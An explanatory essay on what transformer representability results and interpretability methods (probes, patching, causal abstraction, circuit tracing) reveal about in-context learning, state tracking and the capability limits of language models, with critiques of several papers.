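*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) examines cases where algorithms give different answers. If there are fewer examples than variables, many weight vectors fit perfectly. For the single example x = (1, 1) and y = 2, both (2, 0) and (1, 1) fit, and least squares by convention picks the shorter one, (1, 1). Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it picks an even shorter vector.

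For functions of eight variables, the best match depended on the network's depth:

| Layers | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | one gradient step, though the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | least squares |

When the labels were noisy, large networks matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise, so training had evidently adapted the method to the data. But the only versions of gradient descent in the comparison were one step on all the examples and one pass through them one at a time. A deep network that takes many gradient steps would also end up close to least squares, so the comparison doesn't rule out that possibility.

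Akyürek and colleagues then used probes to look inside the networks for the sum of all xᵢyᵢ and the least-squares weights. In the example with two pairs, the sum is 10 and the weight is 2. The probes could recover the sum from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. They did much worse on a control network that was trained on only one linear function and so didn't have to learn it from context.

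The order makes sense for a network that computes the sum first and uses it to find the weights. But both algorithms need the sum. Gradient descent multiplies it by η/N, and least squares with one variable divides it by the sum of all xᵢ². A network may not use what a probe can read, but even if this one uses the sum, finding it doesn't favor either algorithm.

### Do pretrained language models use gradient descent?

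All of these networks learned from regression problems or similar tasks. Language models learn to predict ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples is a by-product. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that networks trained on such tasks provide little evidence about language models.

Some of their arguments concern the construction. Its output matrix contains η/N, so the weights would have to change with N, the number of examples. In the worked example, listing each pair twice doubles the layer's output from 6 to 12. Least squares and a gradient step of size 0.4 on the average error both still give 6. This is a real defect of linear attention. Softmax attention divides by the number of positions automatically, but it adds the constant that a second head has to cancel.

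They also calculate that the construction would make more than 99.99 percent of the entries in Llama-7B's key and query matrices zero, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros. That argument is weak because only certain products of the matrices matter, as von Oswald and colleagues had already noted. Multiplying the key matrix by an invertible matrix and making a compensating change to the query matrix can remove the zeros without changing any attention score. Many different weights can therefore carry out the same algorithm, which also weakens a further argument, that the weights of the language model GPT-J kept changing in training while its in-context learning stayed about equally good.

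The behavioral evidence is stronger. A gradient step on the average error doesn't depend on the order of the examples. But when Shen and colleagues gave Llama-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning with methods that depend on order because they process examples one at a time. This rules out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent. The model might still approximate it, because under a causal mask the first example can't receive information from later ones, so a network with several layers would process the first example differently from the last one.

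They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples, using four text classification datasets. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the two methods favored different output tokens. On a set of news articles, fine-tuning reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and 69 percent with 512. The researchers suggest that a language model may use in-context examples mainly to recognize a task it has already learned.

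This comparison is evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model. Von Oswald and colleagues make a different claim, because the model that learns in their construction is a small linear one stored in the vectors of the context. To test something closer to this claim, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, but they say they could not search all the parts of the network where a smaller model might be hidden. They also say that equivalence for every task may be too strong a hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues expected gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and perhaps to be one mechanism among many.

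Language models may still do something like a gradient step on some tasks. But the construction and the small trained networks give little reason to assume that a particular model does so on a particular prompt.

### Induction heads as a rival explanation

An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. Suppose the context is "a b a c a b a". The current token, "a", has appeared three times before, followed by "b", "c" and "b". A head that attends equally to these three successors predicts "b" with probability 2/3 and "c" with probability 1/3. This version, called a statistical induction head, learns from the context without fitting a line.

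Olsson and colleagues first identified induction heads in large language models in 2022, and the circuit became one of the leading explanations of in-context learning. In both this explanation and the gradient-descent account, the network compares the current input with earlier ones and combines what came with them. The result is an induction head if attention goes only to exact matches, and a gradient step if the weight of each example is proportional to a dot product.

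Induction heads and in-context gradient descent both need a preparatory step when inputs and labels are separate tokens, as they are in text. An induction head's first layer copies each token into the position after it. Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar step when they trained a two-layer network on alternating inputs and labels. Shortly before the network's error dropped, the first layer's output at each input began to depend strongly on the next token, which was that input's label. The final error matched that of one gradient step rather than two, which suggests that the first layer only combined each input with its label and the second layer performed the gradient step.

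### Three ways to match a longer history

Predicting the next token often requires more than the last token. In-context *k*-gram prediction looks for earlier places where the last *k* tokens occurred in the same order, and predicts from what followed them. This is the natural method for a Markov process of order *k*, a random sequence in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the *k* symbols before it.

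Earlier constructions used two layers with *k* heads in the first, where one head copied the previous token, another the token before that, and so on. In *Transformers on Markov data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved that three layers with one head each are enough for any *k*. They also gave a version without layer normalization or feed-forward parts, in which the number of layers grows like log *k*.

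The three-layer construction packs the recent history into one vector by giving each older token twice the weight of the one after it. For k = 3, the newest token gets weight 1, the one before it 2 and the oldest 4. The history "a b a" then has a total of 5 for "a" and 2 for "b":

| History, oldest first | Totals for a and b | Dot product with (5, 2) | After rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
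| a b a | (5, 2) | 29 | 1 |
| a a b | (6, 1) | 32 | 0.977 |
| b a a | (3, 4) | 23 | 0.854 |

No two histories have the same totals, because each number has only one binary representation. But the plain dot product gives the highest score to the wrong history, "a a b". Layer normalization fixes this by rescaling the vectors so that the exact match always scores highest. The first layer forms these vectors, the second passes each one to the next position, and the third attends to the positions whose preceding history matches the current one. The number of bits of precision needed grows with *k*.

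Training also worked better than earlier experiments had suggested. One earlier study reported that single-head networks could not use more than one previous token. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained for longer, networks with two layers and one head per layer learned processes of order 4, and networks with three layers learned processes of order 8.

Low error doesn't show that these networks double the weights as the proof does. The three constructions compute the same predictions but require different attention patterns. In the first, each of the *k* heads attends to a position a fixed distance back. In the one with about log *k* layers, successive layers attend one, two, four and more positions back. In the three-layer construction, a single head spreads its attention over the last *k* tokens, with more weight on older ones. One could look for these patterns in a trained network, but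 finding none might only mean that the network uses a fourth method.

### Two mechanisms in the same architecture

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show that one architecture can learn different algorithms for the same task. They generated random Markov processes of order 1 with ten states, which they call chains. Each chain is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A two-layer transformer of width 64 saw sequences from *K* such chains and had to predict each next state. It could use four strategies:

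| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Works on new chains | predict the states that are common in this sequence | predict what followed the current state earlier |
| Works only on training chains | recognize the chain from its common states and recall its table | recognize the chain from its pairs of states and recall its table |

The network used each of these strategies at some number of chains and some stage of training. It formed a statistical induction head for the strategy in the upper right. It formed a different circuit for the one in the lower right, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head.

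In both circuits, the first attention layer retrieves the previous state at each position. In the task recognition head, the first feed-forward part then turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence instead of searching for matches. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and the second feed-forward part combines it with the current state to make the prediction. The feed-forward parts are essential because, if each pair's vector were just the sum of one vector for the first state and one for the second, the pairs ab and ba would have the same average as aa and bb.

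The researchers identified the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measuring how much the predictions changed. Networks restricted to the important connections, with minor alterations, kept much of their performance. In another test, they took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain, which shows that it uses the vector in the way the explanation requires.

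Which circuit appears depends on the number of chains and the length of training. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognize them before an induction head could form. With more, memorizing took longer and the induction head formed first. With enough training, the network then switched to memorizing, because recognizing a known chain takes fewer tokens than estimating its probabilities from scratch. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this switch stops occurring at about 7,000 chains, when the network no longer has the capacity to store and retrieve so many tables.

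Two experiments tested the idea of a race between memorizing and building the induction head. Slowing down the part of training that builds the induction head roughly doubled the first threshold. Directly indicating to the network which chain its input came from, which makes memorizing easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. Neither change affected what the induction-head weights could represent.

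Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Among 64 networks trained with 94 chains from different random starts, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. A theorem about what this architecture can represent could not have predicted which algorithm a particular network would learn.

Success on new chains doesn't show that a network has an induction head, because a network could make the same predictions using task vectors. Gibson and colleagues found that task vectors can support optimal predictions on unfamiliar chains if the vector has room for roughly all 100 transition probabilities and the training data are diverse enough.

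These networks are tiny and their task is artificial, but both mechanisms have counterparts in research on language models. Other researchers have found vectors in language models that seem to represent the task shown in the examples, though according to Gibson and colleagues, nobody had yet traced the circuit that produces them. Such vectors would fit Shen and colleagues' suggestion that a language model often recognizes a task instead of learning it from scratch.

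### What evidence would identify the algorithm?

To find out which algorithm a trained model runs, we first need inputs on which the candidate algorithms give different answers. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) distinguish one gradient step from least squares, and sequences from new chains distinguish memorizing from generalizing. Testing the model on such inputs can rule out candidates, but those that remain may include methods nobody has thought of, or different methods that always give the same answer.

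Distinguishing between methods that give the same outputs requires changing an intermediate result and checking whether the output changes by the amount the algorithm predicts. Suppose a two-layer network starts from w = 0 and takes two gradient steps of size 0.2 on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The first step gives w = 1, which leaves residuals (label minus prediction) of 1 and 2. The second step adds (0.2/2) × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5 to w, so the prediction for the query 3 is 4.5. If we change the second residual from 2 to 3 between the layers, the second step adds 0.7 and the prediction rises to 5.1. A network that computed the sums for least squares in its first layer would not use the residuals afterward, so the change should have no effect.

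The evidence is convincing when the predicted effects hold for many inputs and several intermediate results, and the proposed circuit still works with the rest of the network disabled. A single successful change to an intermediate result is not enough, because other algorithms might respond the same way. To support a claim about transformers trained in a certain way, rather than one network, the tests must also cover several random initializations. Claims about language models require tests on a pretrained model with ordinary prompts, because changing the training data alone made the same small transformer learn a different algorithm.

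## How do representability results constrain what we can say about a model's internals?

Representability results can show that a model isn't running a particular algorithm, and they suggest other algorithms to look for. But they also show that transformers can compute the same function in many ways, and that a powerful enough method of analysis can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

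### What the number of layers rules out

In one forward pass, a model can't run an algorithm that needs more dependent steps than its layers can carry out. Suppose a 12-layer model correctly gives the order of five objects after 100 moves. It can't be applying one move per layer, because it would get through only about 12 moves. Applying several moves per layer wouldn't work either, because the model would need to apply more than eight per layer on average, and a table that covers every current order and every list of eight moves has 120⁹ rows, which is more than 10¹⁸. The model could still be combining neighboring moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, because that takes only seven rounds.

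The argument works because it compares a specific number of steps with a specific number of layers. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed size can track five objects at every length, but this theorem doesn't rule out a transformer doing so at length 100.

Depth also constrains where intermediate results can appear. If a model looks up John's mother and then uses the result to look up her profession, her identity must be available before the layer that retrieves her profession. We can therefore reject any proposed circuit that retrieves the profession before identifying the mother.

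### Constructions as candidate circuits

Yang and colleagues offer their recipes partly as a library of idealized circuits for analyzing existing models, but the recipes come with conditions that matter for this use. For example, the recipe for copying the previous token requires hard attention, so a trained softmax head that does this job will probably also put a little attention on other positions.

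The recipes also show that a network can store the same information in many ways. It can store "false" and "true" as 0 and 1, as −1 and +1, or as the pairs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The two pairs have the same mean and variance, which is an advantage because layer normalization then treats both truth values alike. Yang and colleagues found no representation with every desirable property, and a hand-built network may have to switch between several. Someone who looks for only one of these encodings in a trained network could miss a variable stored in another.

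A compiler can turn such recipes into complete networks. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates programs written in RASP, a small language for describing transformer computations, into transformer weights. It turns operations on single positions into feed-forward parts, and operations that select positions and average their values into attention heads. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A feed-forward part marks every "x" with a 1, and the next attention layer averages the marks, as in the construction for MAJORITY.

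Researchers know exactly what a compiled network does, so they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. Another group has used Tracr to evaluate a method that detects circuits automatically. A tool that fails this test has a serious problem, but Lindner and colleagues consider passing it only a minimum bar. Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, and each variable has its own entries in the vector.

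Even a little training can make a compiled network compute differently from the program it was compiled from. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks to fewer dimensions. They froze the original weights, trained only a matrix that translates between the two widths, and penalized any difference from the original network's output at each layer. The network that counts "x" tokens needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones (1 means the same direction). The original network marks a number's target position with a 1 in one of several entries, while the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number.

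If training moves away from a construction's weights even when it starts from them and the objective favors keeping them, we shouldn't expect ordinary training to reproduce them. Looking for the order of the construction's steps is more promising.

### How trained language models track state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested constructions in this way. They fine-tuned language models on a million lists of 100 moves to give the correct order of three or five objects after every move. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers, already trained on ordinary text.

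One of the four algorithms compared uses the parity of a reordering, which is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

| Algorithm | Method | Moves combined after layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | apply one move per layer | 2, 3, 4 |
| Parallel | use a fixed number of layers for any length | all, after a fixed layer |
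| Associative | combine neighboring groups of moves | 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity-associative | find the parity first, then the rest associatively | parity: all, after a fixed layer; the rest: 2, 4, 8 |

The parallel algorithm is an option for three objects because of the shortcut theorem, but not for five if TC0 ≠ NC1.

Li and colleagues used prefix patching to distinguish these algorithms. They ran the model on a list of moves, then on a corrupted list with a different first move. During the corrupted run, they replaced the vectors at the first few positions of one layer with those from the original run, and measured how far the model's answer returned to the original one. If the list has eight moves, the associative algorithm puts the information about the first move that the last position will use at position 2 after layer 1, at position 4 after layer 2, and at the last position itself after layer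 3. The number of positions to restore therefore doubles with each layer, whereas in the sequential algorithm it would grow by one.

They also trained linear probes to read the current order and its parity from each layer. In the associative algorithm, each layer should double the length of the lists for which the probes can read the order.

Some of the trained models matched the associative algorithm and the rest matched the parity-associative one, even when the training runs differed only in the order of the data. Probing and patching always identified the same algorithm for a given model. There was no sign of the sequential algorithm. There was also no sign of the parallel one, even with three objects, where it is theoretically possible.

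In the parity-associative algorithm, restoring earlier positions can't correct the parity once the last position has computed it from the corrupted list. A model using this algorithm should then give an answer with the wrong parity, and the parity-associative models did. They also had attention heads in early layers that focused on moves with odd parity, while the associative models had no such heads.

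Some of the models Li and colleagues trained learned parity over 100 moves, which is surprising because the small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed on PARITY with only eight bits. This may be because Li and colleagues gave their models the right answer after every move, so each list also contained many short, easy problems.

Earlier training strongly affected which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while untrained ones tended to learn the parity-associative algorithm. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pretrained Pythia models consistently switched to the parity-associative algorithm when Li and colleagues first trained them to predict only the parity. Untrained models always learned the associative algorithm if they had first learned to predict artificial documents with recurring topics. Using documents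 of random symbols instead, as a control, made no difference.

This is good evidence about the order in which the models combine moves. But Li and colleagues point out that the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm. The associative algorithm could handle 4,096 moves in 12 layers by doubling the number of moves it combines at each layer, yet the models' accuracy dropped steeply not far beyond the training length. The models therefore learned something less general than the algorithm in the proof. We also don't know whether language models use either method to follow events in ordinary text.

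### Many attention patterns for one task

The attention patterns in the state-tracking experiments fitted the other evidence, but attention patterns can be uninformative even when a model solves its task almost perfectly. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied bracket strings such as [ ( ) ], with several types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth. After [ ( ) the only closing bracket allowed is ], because the round brackets have already closed. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, and a head that always attends to the last unmatched bracket would be easy to interpret as this stack. Earlier researchers had found heads like this.

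However, a head that attends equally to all positions can do the job as well. Suppose the first layer has worked out each bracket's type and depth. An opening bracket then adds 1 to the entry for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1 from the same entry:

| Bracket | Square, depth 1 | Round, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [ | +1 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | +1 |
| ) | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 |

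Only the unmatched bracket remains in the sum, and a feed-forward layer can use it to determine which bracket must close next. Attending equally to all positions gives the average instead of the sum, but layer normalization can undo the division by the length.

Wen and colleagues study two-layer transformers whose first layer gives only each bracket's type and depth. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a network can be optimal at every length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer. Any attention pattern that allows this cancellation will do, and most such patterns look nothing like a stack.

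Training doesn't favor the interpretable pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns didn't resemble a stack. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on the same string was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output, the difference fell to 0.24, so the solutions vary more when the architecture leaves more freedom.

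Looking at a single weight matrix can mislead us too. Wen and colleagues prove that setting some weights to zero can turn a sufficiently large random transformer into a close approximation of any given smaller one. Half of the large network's layers are enough, and the others can pass their input along. Since these idle layers can be anywhere, two networks that compute different functions can share any particular matrix. This is an existence proof, so we can't infer from it how often trained networks are like this.

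Neither result rules out understanding a network as a whole, and the cancellation theorem suggests measuring how well matched pairs of brackets cancel out. Among networks with a fixed first layer, those with better cancellation also did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Penalizing a network for changing its predictions when a string began with matched brackets improved both cancellation and accuracy on long strings.

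### When the probe does the computing

Different contexts almost always give different internal vectors, so a powerful enough probe can predict any property of the context from those vectors, even in a network with random weights. A probe's success alone therefore doesn't show that the network has computed the property.

For example, if a network stored five bits as a binary fraction but never computed their parity, a probe could compute it with about twenty hidden units, roughly one for each time the parity changes as the fraction increases.

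John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the example with five bits, random labels for the 32 strings would switch about 16 times on average. The same probe could learn those labels too, so its selectivity would be close to zero.

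Measuring a probe's selectivity as well as its accuracy can change the conclusion. Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. It is therefore unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that later layers use the information, so one still has to intervene.

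### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Interventions on the network must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the task of deciding whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

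For A A B C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no. For D E F F, the right pair matches. If we replace the first input's result for the right pair with the second input's, the answer should change to yes. To test a network, researchers make the same swap in the part of a layer that supposedly stores this result. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

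Networks rarely store a variable in a separate group of neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible map to the layer's vector, swap part of the result, and map it back. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs, no groups of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but parts of the rotated vector did.

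The map can do computation that the circuit does not. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that stores whether the left pair matches and the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. It never computes whether the right pair matches, but comparing the two stored bits gives that information, and a map that includes this comparison is reversible. With this map, every swap gives the predicted answer, so the circuit appears to check each pair separately.

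Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this works very generally. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under these conditions:

- The number of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different vectors in every layer.
- In every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
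- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly speaking, the map can recover the whole input from the vector and run the algorithm itself. After a swap, it outputs a vector that makes the network give the required answer.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps, even for networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one variable records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. With a complex map, the algorithm matched even randomly initialized Pythia models perfectly.

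### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, and most researchers allow only linear ones. A linear map couldn't produce the false match in the circuit with four inputs, because comparing two bits isn't a linear operation. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map matched the largest Pythia model only to about the extent that the model had learned the task, while a complex map matched it at every stage of training.

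Restricting the map from a network's activations to variables to be linear assumes that the network stores those variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks can represent variables this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map, which may miss a variable, and a complex one, which may appear to find a variable the network doesn't have.

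Another reply is that the map should work on inputs it hasn't seen. Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names absent from its training data, and it performed poorly. Their theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it generalizes, so this test rules out maps that have merely memorized their training examples.

The two replies are not enough even together, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed in November 2026. They found linear maps that pass the swap test on new inputs by connecting two unrelated parts of a network. For example, a network might store a number *c* that is 1 if adding the last digits produces a carry and −1 otherwise, without using *c* later. Another number, *s*, is normally 0, but setting it to −1 lowers the answer by 10 and setting it to 1 raises it by 10. A linear map can describe these by the new coordinates

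u = c and w = s − c/2

When the network adds 27 and 64, there is a carry, so *u* = 1 and *w* = −1/2. If we replace *u* with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry (*u* = −1), and leave *w* unchanged, mapping back gives *s* = *w* + *u*/2 = −1, and the network outputs 81 instead of 91. An algorithm with a carry variable would give the same answer, but the network never uses *c* to set *s*, and only the map connects the two.

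Something like this seems to happen when Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. Researchers found a two-dimensional part of layer 20 that appeared to contain the carry. Removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.1 percent on average. This doesn't prove that the part was unused, because the model may have compensated for the loss. But the geometry is also consistent with the part being unused, since the direction that separates sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changes the answer. The corresponding directions could line up for subject-verb number agreement, a comparison case that the researchers considered genuine.

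The same method also found a rule in Pythia-1B that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. These examples used maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Rotations can provably produce such false features too, though only under stricter conditions.

A successful swap therefore needs support from other tests. One is to remove the proposed part and see whether normal performance suffers. Another is to look for its effects on a different kind of input. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this with Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They varied how often the symbols B and C appeared in artificial prompts and selected eight attention heads that strongly influenced the model's response to the counts. The model then read sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and had to answer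 whether more of them supported one state than the other. Switching off the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

So these heads matter beyond the prompts used to select them. But the result doesn't establish which algorithm they run, and other sets of heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols sometimes worked badly for another ordering.

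### Two-step recall in a production model

A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model with many layers can represent this as two lookups in a row. It can also represent a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which it might have learned from text that mentions both. Representability results allow either method, and both give the same answer, so we can't tell from the results or the answer which one a trained model uses.

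Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of many *features* that are each active in only a few contexts and often easy to interpret. They then traced how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the answer for a given prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

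To test the two-step path, the researchers intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Texas features made the model favor other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This evidence is stronger than a successful swap found by alignment search, because the researchers trained the features to reproduce the model's feed-forward computations, not to make this swap work, and because suppressing the Texas features affected the normal answer. It also fits the depth argument, since the state has to be available before the model can look up the capital.

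But much of the computation remained unexplained. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moves between positions but not why the heads attend where they do. The substitute also reproduces the feed-forward parts imperfectly, and the analysis includes the difference as an uninterpreted error term. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

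## What do representability results say about the limits of a model's capabilities?

Two-step recall is easy for a network with dozens of layers, but other computations are provably beyond a transformer of fixed size. Such proofs imply a permanent limit on AI systems, as some writers conclude, only if real inputs are long enough for the theorem to apply, typical inputs are as hard as the worst ones, and the system must answer in a single forward pass. Usually at least one of these conditions fails.

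### Counting operations

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues for a limit on models' capabilities by counting operations. It estimates that a transformer of width *d* performs about N²·d operations when it reads *N* tokens, whatever task they describe. It then applies the time hierarchy theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965), which shows that a computer with substantially more time can solve additional problems. The paper concludes that if a prompt contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, with *n* smaller than *N*, any language model or agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

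This is partly right, since a fixed-size transformer that answers in one pass can't solve a problem at every input length if the problem takes more steps than the pass performs. But a pass rarely has too few operations. Sikka and Sikka counted 109,243,372,873 operations when Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, read 17 tokens. For the same input, with N = 17 tokens and a model width of d = 3,072, the formula N²·d gives only about 890,000, because it leaves out the multiplications by the model's weights, which take about two operations per weight for every token.

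Depth limits a transformer much more tightly than the total amount of computation does. Tracking the positions of five objects as they are rearranged takes one table lookup per move, which is far less computation than a forward pass performs. But if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-size transformer can do this in one pass for move sequences of every length.

Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's main examples, is within the paper's limit of N²·d operations. A prompt that writes out two *n* × *n* matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so the limit is at least 4n⁴·d, which is always more than the n³ multiplications of the schoolbook method. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the limit is more than a trillion operations, while the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. Mathematicians have also known faster methods since 1969. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems need more time, but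 it doesn't show that matrix multiplication is one of them.

Another example is the task of listing every string of *k* tokens from a set of *n*. With n = 2 and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, or 10,240 tokens of output. The model runs a pass for each token it writes, so the computation grows with the length of the answer. Counting the strings doesn't require listing them, because there are n^k, which takes only a few multiplications to compute. Yet Sikka and Sikka say a model can't even answer how many there are.

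### What written steps and tools add

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem in P if they may write polynomially many tokens. Written reasoning adds more passes through the model. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the limits of a single pass, partly because each pass still does the same amount of computation, but this reason doesn't account for the additional passes.

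They also object that token budgets are too small for many tasks, which is a real restriction. Solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and more than a billion for thirty. No model will write out a billion moves, but it can write a few lines of code that print them. If it has a tool for running code, the token budget no longer limits the height of the tower.

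An agent can check a matrix product much faster than it can compute one, contrary to the paper's further argument that agents can't check each other's work because checking an answer generally takes as long as finding it. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the agent can choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2, so its chance of passing twenty independent checks is less than one in a million.

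Sikka and Sikka count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare when checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, but their count assumes that every route is checked individually. A standard method that stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities takes roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes Vishal Sikka as saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations", which is far less pessimistic than the headline. The article also reports that OpenAI researchers reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their objection is reasonable, since a proof that a model can't find the right answer doesn't show that it must give a wrong one. Futurism doubts, however, that any popular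 chatbot abstains often enough.

Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* makes the weaker claim that engineering can raise the ceiling but can't remove it, and that a model can't tell when it has reached the limit. Every finite computer has a ceiling in this sense, so the first point isn't specific to AI agents. The second point doesn't follow from the theorem, because noticing that a problem involves 1,000 cities takes far less computation than solving it.

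The results of current systems don't suggest a low limit on capabilities either. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra could reason in writing before it answered.

### Long inputs and worst cases

A theorem about all input lengths may not constrain a model at the lengths people use. The limit on tracking five objects cannot explain the mistakes that a model with dozens of layers makes on prompts of ordinary length, and neither can the limit that Chen and colleagues proved for transformers with several layers.

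Many theorems also concern only the worst case. Some proofs that hallucination is inevitable use a diagonal argument. They list all possible models and questions, and define the correct answer to the *n*th question as something other than the *n*th model's answer, so every model gets at least one question wrong. But this doesn't show how often a model is wrong, or whether anyone would ever ask that question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) therefore warns against drawing practical conclusions from such theorems too quickly.

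Some problems are as hard on typical inputs as on the worst ones, and tracking five objects is one of them. Take any list of moves m₁, m₂, m₃ and choose random reorderings r₁, r₂, r₃. Then replace the three moves with these:

1. m₁, then r₁
2. undo r₁, then m₂, then r₂
3. undo r₂, then m₃, then r₃

If we treat each line as a single move, the new list is completely random. Its result differs from the original result only by r₃, which we can undo. So if a transformer were right on 90 percent of random lists, we could use it to solve any list by disguising the list in several ways and taking the most common answer. Disguising a list takes only constant depth, so under essentially the same conjecture as before, no fixed-size transformer can be right on most random lists of every length. The worst-case limit therefore extends to typical lists here, but it still matters only for very long ones.

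### From a failure to an inability

A model can fail at a task that its architecture can represent, because training didn't find the right weights, as with small transformers on PARITY, or because the prompt or the tokenization interfered. A model's failures therefore don't by themselves establish a limit on what it could ever do, though people also argue in that direction. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, for example, suggests that the uneven performance of language models results from their intrinsic limitations.

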